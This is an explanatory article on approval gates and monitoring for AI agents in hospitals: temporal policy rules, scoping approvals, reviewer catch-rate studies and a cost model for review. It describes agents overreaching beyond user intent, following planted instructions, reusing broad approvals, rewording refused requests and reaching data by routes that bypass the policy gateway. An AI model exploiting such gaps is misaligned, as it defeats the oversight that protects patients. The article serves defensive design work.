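According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, Dogwood also keeps history for at most 24 hours and only within one session, whose ID the calling software supplies. A new session starts with an empty history. This is safe for a rule that requires approval, because the agent has to obtain the approval again, but a numerical limit would reset. The example hospital's cap of 500 reminders a day would restart with every session, so it still belongs in the reminder tool. Adding or updating a history-based rule also ends open sessions, and agents lose any approvals they haven't yet used, so administrators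 should make such changes when few sessions are open.

The platform logs every decision to permit or refuse a call, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. That log can show that an approval was on record, but not what the reviewer saw or how long they looked at it, so the approval tool has to record those details. The history of tool calls is also sensitive, because it can show which patients' records the agent opened.

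### A rule for sending records to another clinic

In plain words, the hospital's rule might be:

*The agent may send a patient's records to an outside clinic only if the medical records office has approved that release, for that patient and that clinic, and the agent has fetched the decision within the past 30 minutes. Each approval covers one sending.*

Suppose the records office makes its decisions in a separate workflow. One tool, `get_decision`, fetches the decision, and another, `send_records`, sends the files. Each release has a number that refers to a saved set of files. In Dogwood, the rule takes three statements:

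```
// Make both tools available.
permit (
  principal,
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"Records___get_decision",
    AgentCore::Action::"Records___send_records"
  ],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
);

// Refuse to send without a matching approval.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Records___send_records",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
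)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 30m
  AgentCore::Action::"Records___get_decision"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.releaseId: context.input.releaseId,
    output.patientId: context.input.patientId,
    output.clinicId: context.input.clinicId,
    output.approved: true
  }
};

// Refuse to use the same release twice.
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Records___send_records",
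  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ARN>"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
  AgentCore::Action::"Records___send_records"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.releaseId: context.input.releaseId
  }
};
```

`<gateway ARN>` is a placeholder for the gateway's AWS identifier. Fields that begin with `output` hold what the decision tool returned, and those that begin with `context.input` hold what the agent is now trying to do. If the records office approved sending Ms Reyes's file to Riverside, the agent can't use that approval for another patient or another clinic.

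The approval has to come from the approval tool's output. The trading example in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) instead checks for the word "approved" in the tool's input. The agent writes that input, so it might be able to approve its own trade, depending on how the tool works.

The restrictions are `forbid` rules because a `forbid` rule blocks a call even if other rules permit it. AWS's trading example instead puts its conditions in separate `permit` rules, one requiring a recent price and another requiring approval for large trades. Because a call needs to match only one `permit` rule, a $30,000 trade with a recent price would go through without approval.

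The 30 minutes start when the agent fetches the decision, not when the records office makes it. If a clerk approves a release on Monday and the agent fetches the decision on Thursday, the approval still counts as new under the rule. The decision tool should therefore stop returning `approved: true` for old approvals.

AWS also offers a service that translates written policies into Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* cautions that the service's checks can confirm a rule is valid, but not that it means what its author intended. Some ordinary hospital rules can't be translated. For instance, Dogwood can't recognise weekends, so it can't apply a stricter rule on Saturdays, when the records office is closed.

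A hospital can first run a new rule in log-only mode to see what it would have refused. Tests should include calls that the rule ought to refuse. One rule in AWS's trading example is meant to withdraw trading rights after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, but as printed it grants them only after those 15 minutes. A test that tried only one permitted trade in a new session would still pass.

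### Approvals that cover too much

The discharge tool in AWS's patient-record demonstration checks the session for the word "approved" before it asks a supervisor. The check doesn't include the patient's ID, so once a supervisor has approved one discharge, the tool will discharge any other patient the agent names in that session, even one in intensive care.

The remedy is to store each approval with the action, the patient and any other details that matter, such as the recipient or the dose, and to have the tool compare them all with the call before running it. Servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) need similar protection. When a server asks a question about a request, the client may hold the server's notes and return them with the retry, and a compromised client could alter them. The protocol requires servers to reject altered notes if they affect authorization, and recommends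 that the notes include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the request's main details. A digest is a short code computed from those details, so an approval for Riverside would fail if the retry named a different clinic.

Limiting an approval to one use requires a separate check from matching it to a specific action. In AWS's trading example, each approval covers one large trade, but the rule doesn't check that the security and amount match what was approved. An adviser could approve a $30,000 purchase of one stock, and the agent could use that approval to buy a different one.

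Users can also approve too much by answering "trust". In the demonstration's hook, "trust" covers the tool for the rest of the session, whichever patient the agent looks up. A doctor who gets tired of the prompts during her first appointment may answer "trust" and then see 20 more patients in the same session. If the agent later follows a planted instruction to read a stranger's medical conditions, no prompt will appear. The check inside the tool is better designed, since its "trust" covers only one type of read for one patient.

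A session may also last longer than the user expects. Strands Agents can save "trust" answers across restarts, and its sample code gives the saved session a fixed name. If a hospital copied that code without changing the name, one doctor's "trust" answer could apply to everyone who used the agent.

"Trust" is reasonable for repeated reads of one patient's record, but it should end when the doctor closes the chart. A hospital shouldn't offer it for medication changes, discharges or outgoing records.

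### Changes and repeats after approval

A reviewer approves an action based on what the record contains at that moment. In the earlier potassium example, a new blood test arrived while the request was waiting. A history-based rule can help a little. AWS's trading example requires a price lookup within 30 seconds before each trade, and a hospital could require the agent to fetch the latest potassium result within five minutes before it changes the order. But that rule doesn't ensure that the doctor saw the result.

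A version number makes the final check for new results more reliable. The approval page saves the version number of the results the doctor saw, and the tool compares it with the current one before changing the order. For outgoing records, the tool should send the saved copy the reviewer saw. If it collects the files again after approval, it could include a letter about addiction that someone filed in the meantime.

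An agent can also carry out part of an approved action twice. When Strands Agents resumes after an approval, it reruns the interrupted hook or tool from the start, including any steps that came before the approval request. Tools should therefore request approval before doing anything else. For example, a release tool that writes to the patient about the release before asking the records office for approval would send the patient two letters.

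The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a similar weakness because an approved call is a retry of the original one. If the reply to the retry gets lost, the client may send the retry again, and a patient could end up with two orders for the same drug. MCP leaves it to the server to stop anyone from using an approval twice.

The Dogwood records rule above doesn't fully prevent repeats either. It checks for a completed send, so two calls made at almost the same moment can both pass before either has finished. InfoQ describes the same problem with three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers finds none, so all three go through despite a $5,000 limit. Adding up requested transfers instead fixes the limit. Checking for requested sends wouldn't work for the records rule, because the current request would then match itself, as AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*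 explains, and the engine would refuse every send.

A new session would also allow a repeat transmission, since the engine would have no record of the first. The sending tool therefore needs its own permanent list of release numbers. It should mark a number as used before it sends the files and refuse any later call with the same number. If a transmission fails partway, a person should find out what the clinic received before anyone tries again.

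### Routes around the check

A check on one tool doesn't protect the data if the agent can get it through another. AWS's demonstration holds calls to the tool that reads a patient's conditions for approval, but a hospital's agent might also have a tool that searches clinical notes, which usually mention the same conditions. Someone should list every tool that can return a given kind of data, including general search and database tools, and apply the same rule to all of them.

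AgentCore Policy covers only calls that pass through its gateway. If the agent also has a password for the patient database, it can read the records directly, without a policy check. The database should accept the agent's requests only when they come through the gateway. AWS says that history-based rules don't control requests from a gateway to agents or tools in a different AWS account or region. A hospital group that keeps a separate account for each hospital could therefore have requests between hospitals that these rules don't control.

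Programmers can also create a way around the approval check by accident. In the Python version of Strands Agents, a tool can't pause for approval when a program calls it directly instead of through the model. A nightly job that calls the agent's tools this way would need its own approval check.

The hospital can look for these routes with a fictitious patient. Someone gives the patient an unusual diagnosis that appears nowhere else in the system, asks the agent for it in several ways, and refuses every approval request. If the agent still names the diagnosis, its tool call log should show where the agent found it. If the log doesn't show a source, the agent has a route that bypasses the gateway.

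## How many bad actions reviewers catch

The example hospital holds 80 calls a day for approval, which protects patients only if reviewers refuse the bad ones. The catch rate is the share of bad actions that reviewers stop. Few hospitals could state their catch rate, because a mistaken approval looks the same in the log as a correct one. The best estimates come from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many get past the reviewer.

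### Anthropic's test of 1,053 reviewers

The largest of these experiments is the one Anthropic used to defend the automated checks in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

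The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, the model that makes the automated checks, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, although those who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

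The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through. Requiring both approvals for every command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and someone paid to finish a session has little reason to interrupt it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The sample is large enough that chance isn't a serious worry (the 95% interval for the testers runs from about 12% to 16%). But the testers were reviewing computer commands, which even programmers can find hard to read, while a pharmacist can read "warfarin 50 mg" without decoding it. A hospital shouldn't treat 13.6% as an estimate of its own catch rate,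 though the drop over a session suggests that any reviewer with a long queue may catch less as they work through it.

An independent experiment found a much higher rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions.

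The prompts in Yan's study used plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were bad, all of which should raise the catch rate. Some of the overreach was also harmless. For example, 88% of these participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but few people would mind.

### Why approval rates don't measure attention

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this rate doesn't measure how many bad actions they catch, because most prompts are probably safe. For example, if 100 of 10,000 requests are bad and a reviewer refuses 300, the approval rate is 97% whether those 300 include all of the bad requests or none of them.

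Other evidence does suggest that many users have stopped reading approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent. A high approval rate at a hospital may therefore not show that its agent is reliable.

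Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may well review larger decisions better, since they see a plan once, in ordinary language, before they have had time to get bored.

The two percentages don't establish this, though, because a plan contains more to object to than a single step does. If a user would object to 3% of steps however the agent presented them, a 16-step plan would contain at least one objectionable step 39% of the time (1 − 0.97^16). Users can also reject a plan without finding an error in it, because they have thought of a better one. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad plans users approved.

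Reviewing a plan can't catch errors the agent makes after the plan is approved. For example, a user might approve "Send her records to the cardiologist", and the agent might then pick the wrong Dr Lee. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let users approve a whole plan instead of each step. One of them, the coding agent Devin, has a second checkpoint for the finished code. A hospital could similarly require one approval for the agent's plan for a discharge and another for the exact doses and recipients.

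### What clinicians miss

Hospital prescribing systems have long warned doctors about dangerous combinations of drugs, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies.

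Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, only 28 of 382 medication alerts in an emergency department were clinically relevant. Doctors there overrode more than 90% of alerts, and Pharmaceutical Press reports that their response was appropriate in most cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate overrides varied from 3.2% to over 90% across studies, which is too wide a range to plan with. Part of the problem, according to Ray (2026), is that researchers don't agree on what counts as alert fatigue. Alerts can still help when doctors ignore most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing.

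Reviewers at an approval gate usually have to find errors unaided, whereas an alert points out a possible problem. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 test of this by Biro and colleagues. Twenty primary care doctors each checked AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and 4 of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, which implies a catch rate of roughly 25% to 35%. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one message that contained an error.

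The simulation was small, but its task is very close to what an approval gate for patient messages would require. The result supports having someone approve a fixed template once, as the example hospital does for reminders, instead of relying on doctors to proofread each message.

Expertise reduces reviewers' tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions, known as automation bias, but does not eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share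 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, though they presumably could have read most of those images correctly on their own.

Training in AI doesn't remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models critically. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the flawed ones by about 28 points.

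Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common enough for reviewers to expect them, and their job was to correct the text, which is hard to do without reading it. In one simulation, though, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, the example hospital's 80 daily approvals would take six hours.

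Most of these experiments probably overstate what reviewers would catch in practice. Between a fifth and a half of the test cases contained errors, whereas an agent fit for a hospital should make far fewer, and people tend to miss errors that are rare. However, participants may also take less care in a simulation because they know no patient will be harmed. A hospital that hasn't yet measured its own reviewers might assume that a busy reviewer who sees only a short description of each action catches 15% to 35% of the bad ones. This range is a guess from studies of different tasks, but it is safer than assuming 100%, and the rate a hospital assumes strongly affects which actions are worth reviewing.

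### Review in bulk at insurers

The published evidence on health insurers is mostly argument. Knight, in *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, describes large health plans whose AI systems produce thousands of recommendations a day on denied claims, eligibility and data errors. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the batch, and the system records a name and a timestamp. Knight wrote the article for CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, and gives no figures for how many errors reviewers miss. But the volume alone leaves little time for review. For example, ten reviewers who each work seven hours and share 3,000 recommendations would have 84 seconds for each one.

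In a June 2026 Viewpoint in *The Lancet*, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues called human review of medical AI "symbolic reassurance" more than real protection. They argue that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning a system's output, and that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer can't detect harms that fall on particular groups of patients.

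Insurers especially can't rely on reviewers to catch bias against groups of patients. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time can't notice that the agent recommends denial more often for, say, disabled patients from one ethnic minority. No improvement to the approval screen will reveal that pattern, so the insurer has to look for it across thousands of decisions.

Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Batch approval clearly doesn't give reviewers enough time. It may also deny them the authority they need, if managers pressure them about the backlog when they send back too many recommendations.

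Knight's most useful suggestion is that insurers save the exact data, rules and recommendation behind each decision. She says most plans can show that somebody looked at a case but not what that person saw. With these records, a second reviewer could recheck a random sample of approved recommendations and count the errors the first reviewer missed.

### Software as the reviewer

Anthropic's experiment supports automated review, because the classifier caught six times as many dangerous commands as the testers and wasn't affected by fatigue. Data from real use also supports it. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own approval mode and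 another model graded the harm.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of software reviewer, a monitor that records which files went into each new document. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For one agent, the share of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% when the monitor could block actions as well as report them. This kind of monitor could have caught the summary of Ms Reyes's addiction treatment, which had lost its label by the time the agent tried to email it.

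Reviewers can also approve bad actions that an automated check has correctly flagged. One group in Yan's study saw only the actions that a model escalated. These were all 7 overreach actions and 3 of the 11 actions that the user's task required. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. Blocking every escalated action would have prevented all of the overreach, but it would also have stopped the agent from doing three things the user wanted.

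Automated reviewers do worse on realistic mistakes than on obvious ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its automated reviewer, a classifier, missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. A similar mistake could happen in a hospital if a doctor typed "get her ready for surgery on Friday" and the classifier treated this as permission to stop the patient's blood thinner.

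A clinical reviewer also needs information that Anthropic deliberately withholds from this classifier. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could sway it toward a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain planted instructions. Those are good precautions for programming, but a clinical agent would get a patient's potassium level from a tool call. A classifier built this way would receive the agent's request to prescribe potassium, but not the test result showing that the patient already has too much. If a hospital gives the classifier access to the chart, instructions planted there can reach it too.

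The agent and its reviewer may also make the same errors, particularly if they run on similar models. If a smudge on a scanned letter makes "mcg" look like "mg", a reviewing model may misread the dose for the same reason the agent did. Human reviewers can repeat the agent's errors too, because they often work from its summary, but a pharmacist who knows the usual dose can judge the dose without relying on the scan. Where possible, at least one check should use a different source, such as fixed dose limits in the pharmacy system.

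Human review also matters for accountability. A classifier can't lose a licence or answer to a bereaved family, and some laws require a qualified person to decide. But requiring a human signature can also put the blame in the wrong place. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and can't serve as a failsafe. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), law professor W. Nicholson Price II also thinks that oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians. Abulibdeh and colleagues would move liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. If a hospital gives a nurse eight seconds per request, it seems right to hold the hospital responsible for what she misses.

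For the example hospital, the sensible arrangement is to run the software check first and let it block clearly wrong actions. The prescriber still decides on every medication change, because these studies tested automated reviewers on code, email and office documents, but not on drug orders.

### Ways to raise the catch rate

Sending reviewers fewer requests is the most popular remedy. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes an academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. After the centre cut the volume by 75%, doctors became more willing to accept the remaining alerts. Clinicians also accept narrow alerts more often than drug-interaction alerts, of which they typically accept about 20%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug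 alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts (63%) about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs.

There is little evidence that fewer requests cause better decisions. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift described themselves as less vigilant than those who got fewer than 10, but they may also have worked on busier wards, which are tiring for other reasons. In Yan's study, one group wrote standing rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each type of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% for those who saw every prompt. They had chosen "ask" for most rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreach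 they were asked about. In Anthropic's experiment, even fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the only cause.

There is stronger support for giving reviewers better evidence in the approval request. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to decide whether to approve an agent's actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

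| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions refused | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 67.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked to a statement of the outcome | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

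Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising it better is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Reviewers with the fullest screen also refused more harmless actions, which could delay care in a hospital. Still, the fullest screen adds little reviewing time. For the example hospital's 80 requests, the median times imply about 44 minutes of reviewing a day instead of 22.

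In Ms Reyes's case, a request built this way would quote the restriction on the original letter, name the housing office as the recipient, and show that the summary draws on a letter from the addiction unit. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user could recover from the action.

The agent's own explanations help reviewers less. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a trial in which clinicians working with biased AI predictions were 61.7% accurate, and 63.9% accurate when they also saw the AI's explanations, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. If a hospital follows AWS's advice to show the agent's reasoning, it should show the facts a reviewer can check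 before the reasoning.

A second opinion can direct reviewers' attention to the right cases. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which had errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which cue helped. The traffic light looks easy to copy, and using different model families should reduce the risk of shared errors, but reviewers might stop reading anything marked green.

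Software can also make it harder to ignore a warning. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. A reminder alone was close to useless, with only 0.99% of the flagged prescriptions withheld. The figure was 54.2% when doctors had to either revise the prescription or write down a reason, and 96.91% when they had to revise it. The hospital assigned different kinds of error to each level of warning, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the added friction.

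Human review had little practical effect at the same hospital. Pharmacists could review prescriptions when the doctor gave a reason for ignoring a warning, but they reviewed only 1,384. If they didn't respond within 30 seconds, the software counted that as approval, which happened with 295 prescriptions. Doctors could overrule pharmacists' objections, and 58 of the 60 prescriptions in which they did so went ahead. Mandatory stops also carry risks. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that a near-total block on a dangerous drug combination delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

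Finally, a hospital can plant its own test cases. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. The experiments by Anthropic and Biro and colleagues show that planted errors can measure a catch rate, but they didn't test whether planting errors makes reviewers more careful. It may if reviewers know that test cases exist and are told promptly when they miss one.

With one test case a day, a hospital would have only 30 after a month. If reviewers caught 15 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 33% to 67%. That range rules out near-perfect and near-useless review but is too wide to compare two reviewers. The test requests should involve a fictitious patient, and the software must block them even if someone approves them. They should also resemble the agent's real mistakes. For example, last month's dose for the right patient is a better test than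 a thousandfold overdose, because a reviewer has to check the chart to catch the old dose but can spot the overdose just by paying attention.

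## Calculating which actions need approval

Once a hospital has a rough catch rate, it can compare what a review saves with what it costs. It needs five figures for each kind of action:

- *p*, the error rate: the share of the agent's proposed actions that are bad
- *L*, the average loss when a bad action goes ahead
- *c*, the catch rate
- *r*, the cost of the reviewer's time for one request
- *d*, the cost of delaying one action

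An action that runs without review costs *p* × *L* on average. With review, the hospital pays *r* + *d* every time and still suffers the errors that reviewers miss, so the average cost is *r* + *d* + *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Review is the cheaper option when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *r* + *d*

The break-even error rate is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal:

(*r* + *d*) / (*c* × *L*)

If the agent's error rate is above this figure, reviewing the action saves more than it costs.

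*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the standard rule, the cost-loss model, in which a case goes to review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. A 30% chance of a fault therefore justifies a review that costs a fifth of the loss, but not one that costs two-fifths. The model assumes that reviewers catch every fault, so it recommends too much review when they don't.

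The calculation can use time instead of money. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking a draft takes 27 minutes and missing an error wastes 10 hours, so checking saves time on average when the error rate is above 4.5%. Across 540 sessions, an AI reviewer given these times and a stated error rate nearly always checked either every line or none, and switched near the break-even point. If a hospital gives an AI reviewer an error rate that is too low, the reviewer may therefore check nothing.

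Reviewers also refuse good actions. If they wrongly refuse a share *f* of the good ones, and each wrong refusal costs *w*, the break-even error rate rises to

(*r* + *d* + *f* × *w*) / (*c* × *L* + *f* × *w*)

### Sending records to an outside clinic

The example hospital's agent sends 50 sets of records a day to outside clinics. In this example, a misdirected set costs $5,000 in investigation, notification and harm to the patient, and a review costs $4, or six minutes of a clerk's time at $40 an hour. For routine referrals, the delay caused by a review costs nothing. These figures are assumptions, and a hospital should replace them with its own.

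If reviewers catch 90% of bad requests, the break-even error rate is 4 / (0.9 × 5,000), or about 0.09%, so review is worth its cost if the agent misdirects more than one set in 1,125. If they catch only 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment, the break-even rate is 4 / (0.136 × 5,000), or about 0.59%, which is one set in 170. If the agent misdirects one set in 500, review is worth its cost at the 90% catch rate but not at 13.6%.

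Delay can matter as much as the catch rate. If the patient is in another hospital's emergency department and waiting costs $30 on average, the break-even rate for the better reviewers rises from 0.09% to 0.76%. Reviewing one request also delays the requests behind it. *Queue & AI* (2026) therefore prices a reviewer's time by the extra waiting it causes, so a busy office should review fewer kinds of action than a quiet one with the same staff and wages.

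Wrong refusals also raise the break-even rate. If clerks refuse 5% of good requests and each wrong refusal costs $40 to sort out, the rate rises to 0.13% with the better reviewers and 0.88% with the worse ones.

Counting mistakes without considering their costs would be misleading here. Out of 1,000 requests from an agent that is right 99.7% of the time, these clerks would refuse about 50 good ones and catch at most three bad ones. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that handing decisions to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The clerks would be less accurate than the agent, but their 50 wrong refusals would cost $2,000, while three misdirected sets would cost $15,000.

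### Alternatives to poor review

A low catch rate weakens the case for review because each review prevents less harm, but it doesn't make the action any safer to run without review. Suppose the agent sends 0.3% of record sets to the wrong recipient, or about one a week. The table compares five settings and leaves out wrong refusals.

| Setting | Further assumptions | Average cost per sending |
|---|---|---|
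| Run alone | None | $15.00 |
| Wait for approval, poor reviewers | They catch 13.6% | $16.96 |
| Wait for approval, good reviewers | They catch 90% | $5.50 |
| Block, and have staff send the records | $10 of staff time, 0.05% error rate | $12.50 |
| Narrow the tool to the address on the referral, no review | 0.04% error rate | $2.00 |

With poor reviewers, requiring approval costs more than letting the agent run alone. A hospital that compared only these two options would remove the approval step, saving $1.96 per send but still losing $15. Blocking the tool would cost less than either option.

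Narrowing the tool is cheapest, but it only works when the referral has a verified address. If 40 of the 50 referrals sent each day have one and staff send the other 10 by hand, the average cost is $4.10 per referral, which is still less than having good reviewers check all 50.

Improving the review can also save far more than it costs. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the most detailed approval screen raised the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points and added about 17 seconds of reading. If records clerks improved as much, the hospital would spend about 19 cents more and avoid $4.62 in losses per request.

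### How one tier affects another

The calculation so far treats each kind of action separately, but the same people may review several kinds. If extra requests make them less attentive, requiring approval for a low-risk action can lead them to wrongly approve a more dangerous one.

Suppose prescribers already review the hospital's 30 daily medication changes, and the hospital is considering having them also review 200 daily requests for routine follow-up blood tests. Assume that 1% of each are wrong, that a wrong medication change costs $20,000 and a wrong test $200, and that prescribers catch 35% of the errors of each kind. Reviewing a test request takes 12 seconds, or $0.50 of a prescriber's time.

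Each test review costs $0.50 and prevents $0.70 of losses, so the 200 reviews alone would save the hospital $40 a day. But if the longer queue lowers the catch rate from 35% to 30%, the prescribers miss more medication errors, which costs $300 a day, and the gain on the tests shrinks to $20. The hospital ends up $280 a day worse off. Even a one-percentage-point drop would cancel the gain, and a month of planted test cases couldn't detect a change that small.

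Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, found the same effect in a simulation of 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeded a set capacity, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72% of the actions reduced that share to 22%, the lowest possible with that capacity. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it doesn't show how many requests a real reviewer can handle.

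Evidence from clinicians is mixed. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians and found that the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. Seeing more patients made no difference. They also cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. Accepting a reminder isn't the same as catching an error, and the study compared clinicians instead of changing how many reminders each one got.

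Repeated requests seem like good ones to cut. About a quarter of the reminders in that study were repeats to the same clinician about the same patient within a year, and clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders. An agent that resubmits a refused request with slightly different wording creates the same problem, so the software should recognise the repeat and return the earlier refusal.

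A hospital can also make dangerous requests look different from the rest. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, compared hospitals that sorted their drug alerts by severity with hospitals that didn't. According to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*, clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the system sorted them and 34% where it didn't. The 100% rate may mean that the software blocked those orders outright, so sorting alone might achieve less.

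*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load in each risk tier. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation slows the agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. At the example hospital, pausing the blood-test tool on a busy afternoon would be better than letting its requests take reviewers' time away from medication changes.

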